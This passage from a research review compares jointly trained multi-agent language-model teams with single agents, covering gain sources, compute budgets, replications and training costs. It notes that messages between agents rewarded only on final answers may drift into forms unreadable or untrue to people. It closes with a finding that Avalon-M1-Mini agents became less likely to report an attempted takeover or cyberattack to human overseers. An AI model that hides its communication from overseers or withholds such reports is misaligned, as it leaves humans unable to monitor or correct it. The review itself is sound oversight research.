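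AT-GRPO grades programs on known tests, so its coder and tester can't raise the team reward by agreeing on easy tests. But its coding and mathematics teams stop as soon as the two agents agree, and the number of turns fell during training. Zhao, Hu and colleagues interpret the drop as better collaboration. Faster agreement could also mean less checking, although accuracy on the same test sets rose.

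### Testing or replacing one agent

Testing a jointly trained agent on its own can miss a skill it has learned. Eval-Opt's generator learned to finish its answer in the first turn mainly when that answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish it in a later turn. Its first-turn answers were therefore less accurate than those of a model trained alone, even where the team did better.

Other roles were easy to understand and replace. A fixed rule that sends back every unfinished answer did as well as Eval-Opt's trained evaluator at 1.7B and 4B, within measurement noise, though not at 0.6B. The 1.7B Voting aggregators scored within half a point of taking the most common answer. When one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the aggregator with its own adapter chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases. Inspecting each role's outputs showed that some trained roles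 had learned rules a programmer could write in a few lines, which the team's overall score could not show.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues also trained a single model on its own and put it in every role. It matched or beat the jointly trained agents in Voting and in a team with a planner, three workers and an agent that combines their answers. The exception was Eval-Opt with separate adapters, where the jointly trained agents scored higher in mathematics at every model size and in coding at the two smaller sizes.

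In Plan-Path, by contrast, agents trained alone did poorly as a team. Voters and workers each write a complete solution, which a single model already learns to do. The agents in Plan-Path and Eval-Opt have to use each other's output. Whether separately trained agents can replace jointly trained ones seems to depend on how much of the work is responding to a team-mate.

### Messages and unfamiliar partners

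When only the final answer is rewarded, the messages along the way don't have to be readable or even true. An agent could learn an abbreviation that its partner understands but a person doesn't, or a false statement that happens to prompt the right response. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages unusual language, but MAGRPO sets this penalty to zero, and Zeng, Wu and colleagues also train without one.

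We found no measurements of whether messages between jointly trained language models become less readable or less accurate during training. The closest observation is that the queries written by MHGPO's query rewriter came to look less natural to people as they suited the search engine better. The influence measure used for lazy agents only shows whether a message changes the next one, so it can't tell us whether the message's content is true.

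Researchers also know little about how well jointly trained agents work with unfamiliar partners. A direct test would train the same team twice, then combine the planner from one run with the solver from the other. If the mixed team did much worse than the original teams, the agents would have learned conventions that only their own partners share. No such test of jointly trained language models is known. MarsRL's verifier and corrector helped a different solver, DeepSeek V3.1, but they had learned from rewards for their own work rather than a shared reward.

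*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which older kinds of agents, trained by reinforcement learning, did far worse with new partners than with copies of themselves. Language models trained together may have the same problem. The paper's own experiments use language models without joint training in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help each other with limited hints. Teams of Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and teams of o4-mini scored 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-mini players, the score was between those two, so mixing the models did not cause a collapse. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one pair of models.

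Language models that haven't been trained together aren't dependable partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether independently developed agents could coordinate in very simple tasks. Frontier models struggled, largely because they understood the coordination problem poorly and reasoned badly about what their partner believed. Joint training could teach agents to do both better, or it could teach them habits that work with only one partner.

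Varying the tasks may help agents learn more general skills. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that aren't language models with a single partner across very many generated tasks. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. Most of the language-model teams described here train with fixed partners on one kind of task.

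## How much of the reported gain comes from joint training

A trained team usually beats the untrained model it started from by a wide margin, but only part of that margin comes from training the agents together. Some of it comes from using a team, which writes more text per question than a single model and divides the work into roles. Reinforcement learning also makes the model better at the task, as it would without a team.

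### Separating the four sources

| Source of the gain | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More computation per question | a single agent that generates as many tokens as the team |
| Division into roles | an untrained team against the same untrained model working alone, with equal tokens |
| Reinforcement learning of any kind | a single agent before and after training with the same method |
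| Training the agents together | separately trained agents combined into a team, against the same team trained jointly |

Two studies include enough of these comparisons to separate the sources of a gain. Zeng, Wu and colleagues did this for their Voting team, in which three voters answer and an aggregator decides. Zhao, Hu and colleagues did it for AT-GRPO on Plan-Path, where one agent writes code to find a route through a grid and the other chooses the moves. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

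| System | Voting, 4B, mathematics | Plan-Path, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 46.1 | 5.0 |
| Untrained team | 53.0 | 10.0 |
| Model trained alone | 66.6 | 14.5 |
| Separately trained models working as a team | 71.0 | 16.0 |
| Team trained together | 68.2 | 96.0 |

(The 71.0 follows from the published differences. The 14.5 belongs to the better of the two agents trained alone.)

The jointly trained Voting team scores 22.1 points more than the untrained model. Training the model alone adds 20.5 points, and using it in all four roles adds another 4.4. Training the agents together then lowers the score by 2.8. Of the 91-point gain on Plan-Path, 9.5 points come from training the model alone, 1.5 from the team structure and 80 from joint training. The Plan-Path agents depend on each other's output far more than the voters do.

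The share of the gain we attribute to each source depends on the order in which we add the sources. The Voting structure adds 6.9 points with untrained models but 4.4 with trained ones. Both figures include the effect of extra computation, because the Voting team writes four outputs per question and the single model writes one.

### The main studies side by side

A rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of 4 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. Researchers report both kinds of gain, often writing both with a percent sign.

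All gains below are in points. For each study, the table uses the available comparison that comes closest to isolating joint training. The last column lists the comparisons for which we found no result.

| Method and team | Model size | Task | Strongest comparison | Gain | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMOA-RAG: rewriter, selector, generator | 8B | HotpotQA | best rival pipeline | +1.8 (F1) | trained single agent, separate training, equal tokens |
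| MHGPO: rewriter, reranker, answerer | 8B | HotpotQA | trained single agent | +3.7 (F1) | separate training, equal tokens |
| MAGRPO: two coders, one turn | 3B each | CoopHumanEval | trained single 7B agent | +4.5 | separate training, equal tokens |
| AT-GRPO: code writer, planner | 1.7B | Plan-Path | separately trained agents | +80 | equal tokens |
| Dr. MAS: solver, verifier | 8B | mathematics, six sets | trained single agent | +5.7 | untrained team, separate training, equal tokens |
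| MAPoRL: debaters | under 4B | GSM8K | untrained team at its best turn | +3.2 | trained single agent, separate training, equal tokens |
| MarsRL: solver, verifier, corrector | 30B | BeyondAIME | team trained only on the verifier's and corrector's outputs | +2.7 | separate training, equal tokens |
| ReMA: planner, reasoning agent | 7B | mathematics, seven sets | trained single agent | +2.3 | untrained team, separate training, equal tokens |
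| MATPO: planner, search workers | 14B | web research, three sets | trained single agent | +6.9 | untrained team, separate training, equal tokens |
| M-GRPO: main agent, sub-agents | 30B | web research | only the main agent trained further | ahead, but no exact figure | untrained team, separate training, equal tokens |
| Voting: three voters, aggregator | 4B | mathematics | model trained alone, used in every role | −2.8 | equal tokens |
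| Avalon-M1-Mini: lead agent, up to eight specialists | 120B | various benchmarks | same model alone with equal tokens | about a fifth of the team's gain remains | trained single agent, separate training |

The table omits CCPO, SHARP and C3 because their main comparisons are with teams that also train together on a shared reward. Their gains over those teams measure the value of better credit assignment.

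Five methods in the table beat a trained single agent by 2.3 to 6.9 points, but such a lead doesn't show that joint training helped. For example, the 4B Voting team beats one answer from the model trained alone by 1.6 points, but scores 2.8 points lower than the same workflow with that model in every role. Eval-Opt, the team with a generator and an evaluator, was the exception when its agents had separate adapters, so the result depends on the workflow.

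The gain also depends on the task. Dr. MAS has almost no lead with its 7B search team when the agents share weights, and one-turn MAGRPO scores below the trained single agent on HumanEval.

### Trained teams at equal budgets

In mathematics, Eval-Opt gives its generator up to three turns of 5,120 tokens each. With separate adapters, it beat one 5,120-token response from a model trained alone by 7.6 to 8.6 points at the three model sizes. Zeng, Wu and colleagues then raised the single model's limit to 15,360 tokens, the same as three full turns, or to 10,240 for the 1.7B model. This closed most of the gap at the larger sizes. Much of the apparent gain from teamwork therefore came from having more tokens to finish an answer, which fits the evaluator's learned habit of sending back unfinished answers.

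*Avalon-M1* reports the largest test at equal tokens. The company General Reasoning trained a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, to work as an organisation. A lead agent called the CEO hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them use the same weights and receive the same advantage.

With eight specialists, the organisation beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points (p = 0.03). The gain was largest on knowledge work that the agents could divide, and there was none on coding. Letting the single agent think longer, until it generated as many tokens as the organisation, recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent attempts followed by a selector reached similar average scores.

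The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent took and just over half the time the independent attempts took. On EdgeBench, a test with a 12-hour window, teams with two or four specialists started more slowly because they first had to hire and plan. They overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead. Whether the team is better therefore depends on whether the budget limits tokens or time.

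These comparisons do not include a single agent trained in the same way. The model was trained to work in organisations, so it may be weaker alone than one trained to work alone. The organisation-trained model beat Nemotron 3 Super, another model built from the same base, on every benchmark when each used its better configuration, but the two models' training differed in many ways.

Training seems to help models use such a structure. The same organisation lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Avalon-M1-Mini's organisations from 46.3% to 51.8% on 16 held-out benchmarks. Part of that rise may come from the model getting better at the tasks in general rather than cooperating better.

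Zhao, Hu and colleagues ran a rougher test of whether extra computation explains the gain, by training a single agent to revise its own answer over several turns. With the 8B model, this agent averaged 21.1% on coding and 30.4% on mathematics, below the 24.9% and 33.3% of a trained single agent that answers once. More turns alone therefore don't explain AT-GRPO's gains. But the revising agent received no new information between turns, while the team could compare its answers with the results of running code. A single agent that can run code, or that takes a majority vote over several independent answers, would be a stronger baseline.

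### Untrained teams at equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of untrained team on multi-hop questions. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which excluded prompts and final answers. The main team split a question into steps, gave each step an equal share of the budget and combined the results. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

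With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the step-by-step team 36.4%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the team 37.6%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. The comparison may still have favoured the teams, because a single Gemini call tended to produce much less visible thinking than its budget allowed, while a team's several calls together produced more.

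They explain the result with the data processing inequality from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read and $M$ the messages that a team computes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader of $C$ therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$.

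Real models aren't ideal readers. Tran and Kiela point out that a team can match a single agent that makes poor use of a long or noisy context, because well-designed messages may preserve information the agent would overlook. MATPO, which keeps web pages out of its planner's prompt, may be an example. The inequality also doesn't account for training, which could improve both what agents write and how they read it.

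Two other tests of untrained models also found no advantage for teams. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), an automatic search for better prompts, with the model's weights unchanged, raised a single agent's score by 9.7 points and a team's by 11.2 when both used the same total number of model calls. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the two systems tied at 73.9%. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one agent playing all the roles in a single conversation matched teams built from copies of the same model. The single agent needed less computation because it could reuse stored results from earlier in the conversation.

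These negative results may partly reflect the choice of tasks. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites earlier work in which automatically designed teams scored at most a few points higher than a single model with voting, and majority voting accounted for most of the gain from debate. It argues that single mathematics questions, short programs and short factual questions can't show whether a team's structure helps, because one agent can solve them alone. Most of the training studies in the table use tasks of this kind.

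*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) reports a gain when all systems are limited to the same number of calls and the same context length. The trained team passed 74.6% of coding tests, compared with 68.1% for an untrained team built with the AutoGen software and 61.3% for a single model. The trained team also used about a fifth fewer tokens, so longer output doesn't explain its higher pass rate.

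But the trained team also had its own list of permitted actions and a shared summary of decisions, so the 6.5-point lead over the AutoGen team mixes design with training. The single model had no reinforcement learning at all. An open review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asks for the missing test, which is the same team design without reinforcement learning. (The review wrongly says that the study has no comparison with AutoGen.)

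### Replications

We found no independent replication of any method in the table. The closest evidence comes from researchers who ran a rival's method as a baseline, usually with changes.

Wan and colleagues reported that ReMA outperformed a trained single agent with Qwen2.5-7B, but when Zhang, Li and colleagues reran the comparison in their later study of lazy agents, ReMA was 3.1 points behind a trained single agent. The later study used the version of ReMA in which the agents exchange several messages, so it isn't an exact repeat. Still, it shows that the ranking can change with the version of the method and how the single agent is trained.

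MAGRPO diverged in C3's experiment with longer answers. This result is weak evidence against MAGRPO because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

### What joint training costs

AT-GRPO has two agents, up to four turns and four candidates each time an agent writes. One update can therefore require

$$2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$$

model outputs per problem. At most eight of them enter the team's conversation, one for each agent at each turn. The other 24 serve only as comparisons for computing advantages.

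A single agent needs four outputs per problem if it answers once, an eighth of the team's 32, and 16 if it takes four turns, as in the games. Yet a training step on coding took the team only twice as long as the single agent, probably because the two agents write at the same time and often stop early. At about 10 minutes per step on four H100 GPUs, the 150 steps used in the experiments would take the team about 25 hours.

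The difference in the amount of training also affects the comparison of results. In coding, a team learns from up to eight times as many outputs as a single agent trained for the same number of steps. With that many outputs, the single agent could practise on more problems or compare more answers to each one. Giving both the same number of tokens at test time doesn't correct for this, and we found no test of AT-GRPO that does.

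For larger teams, Zhang estimates the cost of one rollout as

$$C_{\text{rollout}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(L_i\,c_{\text{token}} + T_i\,c_{\text{tool}}\big) + C_{\text{orchestrator}}.$$

Sub-agent $i$ of $K$ handles $L_i$ tokens and makes $T_i$ tool calls, $c_{\text{token}}$ and $c_{\text{tool}}$ are the costs per token and per tool call, and the last term is the cost of the lead agent. GRPO multiplies the whole sum by the number of rollouts it compares, often eight. Counterfactual reruns like SHARP's add to this total. The formula is a rough model, not a measurement.

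Most standard training programs are built for one agent and one model, so several groups have written software for teams. PettingLLMs, from Zhao, Hu and colleagues, gives each model its own group of GPUs, where one process generates text and another updates the weights. CPUs run the games, code and tests in isolated environments, and a router sends each agent's outputs to the model that should learn from them. MARTI, from Tsinghua University, supports agents that work in sequence or in parallel over several turns, and trains them with standard single-agent algorithms such as GRPO. Agent Lightning separates running the agents from training them. The agents write their rollouts to a buffer, and the trainer reads from it without waiting for slow rollouts to finish. This saves time, but the trainer may use text generated with slightly outdated weights. Agent Lightning also lets agents train inside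 the software they will later run in, whereas Zhang notes that most methods train in purpose-built environments.

### Larger models and open-ended work

Most of the models in the table have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the results show no simple trend with size. In mathematics, Eval-Opt's lead over one response from a trained single model stayed near eight points from 0.6B to 4B. In coding, its lead was 3.5 points at 0.6B and 3.3 at 1.7B, but at 4B the team was 3.0 points behind. AT-GRPO's mathematics team gained more from training at 8B than at 1.7B. Tran and Kiela cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which the benefits of untrained teams at equal computation shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the base model became stronger. Avalon-M1-Mini shows that joint training can work at 120 billion parameters, but it is one model from one company.

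Few of the studies repeat their training runs. Zeng, Wu and colleagues trained each of their 36 combinations once, and CCPO's results also come from single runs. The number of test questions adds further uncertainty. If a system solves about half of a test set, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is 9 points for the 30 questions of AIME24 and 2 points for the 500 of MATH500. Training the same system again with a different random seed adds variation that this formula leaves out. AT-GRPO's 80 points on Plan-Path are far too large to be noise of this kind. A lead of two or three points from a single run could easily be chance.

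Almost all the training tasks have a known answer or a set of tests, so a program can grade thousands of rollouts easily and consistently. A research report or a business plan has no such check. Qiu and colleagues come closer to open-ended work with 150 writing tasks judged by three expert raters. Their trained team scored 98.7%, compared with 94.2% for the AutoGen team and 90.1% for the single model. These scores measure structure and consistency of style, not whether the text is true or useful. *Avalon-M1* includes harder professional tasks. On FrontierFinance, its organisation scored 42.5%, compared with 38.1% for the same model alone, before any adjustment for tokens.

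Open-ended work also takes longer. Zhang estimates that most academic experiments run for 10 to 100 steps, far fewer than Moonshot reports for its products, and warns that short experiments may overstate how well credit assignment will work in practice.

Training on the result alone can also change behaviour that the grader never checks. In safety tests, Avalon-M1-Mini's agents almost always refused harmful actions throughout training, but they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this was because the agents earned no reward for reporting to people outside the organisation, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.
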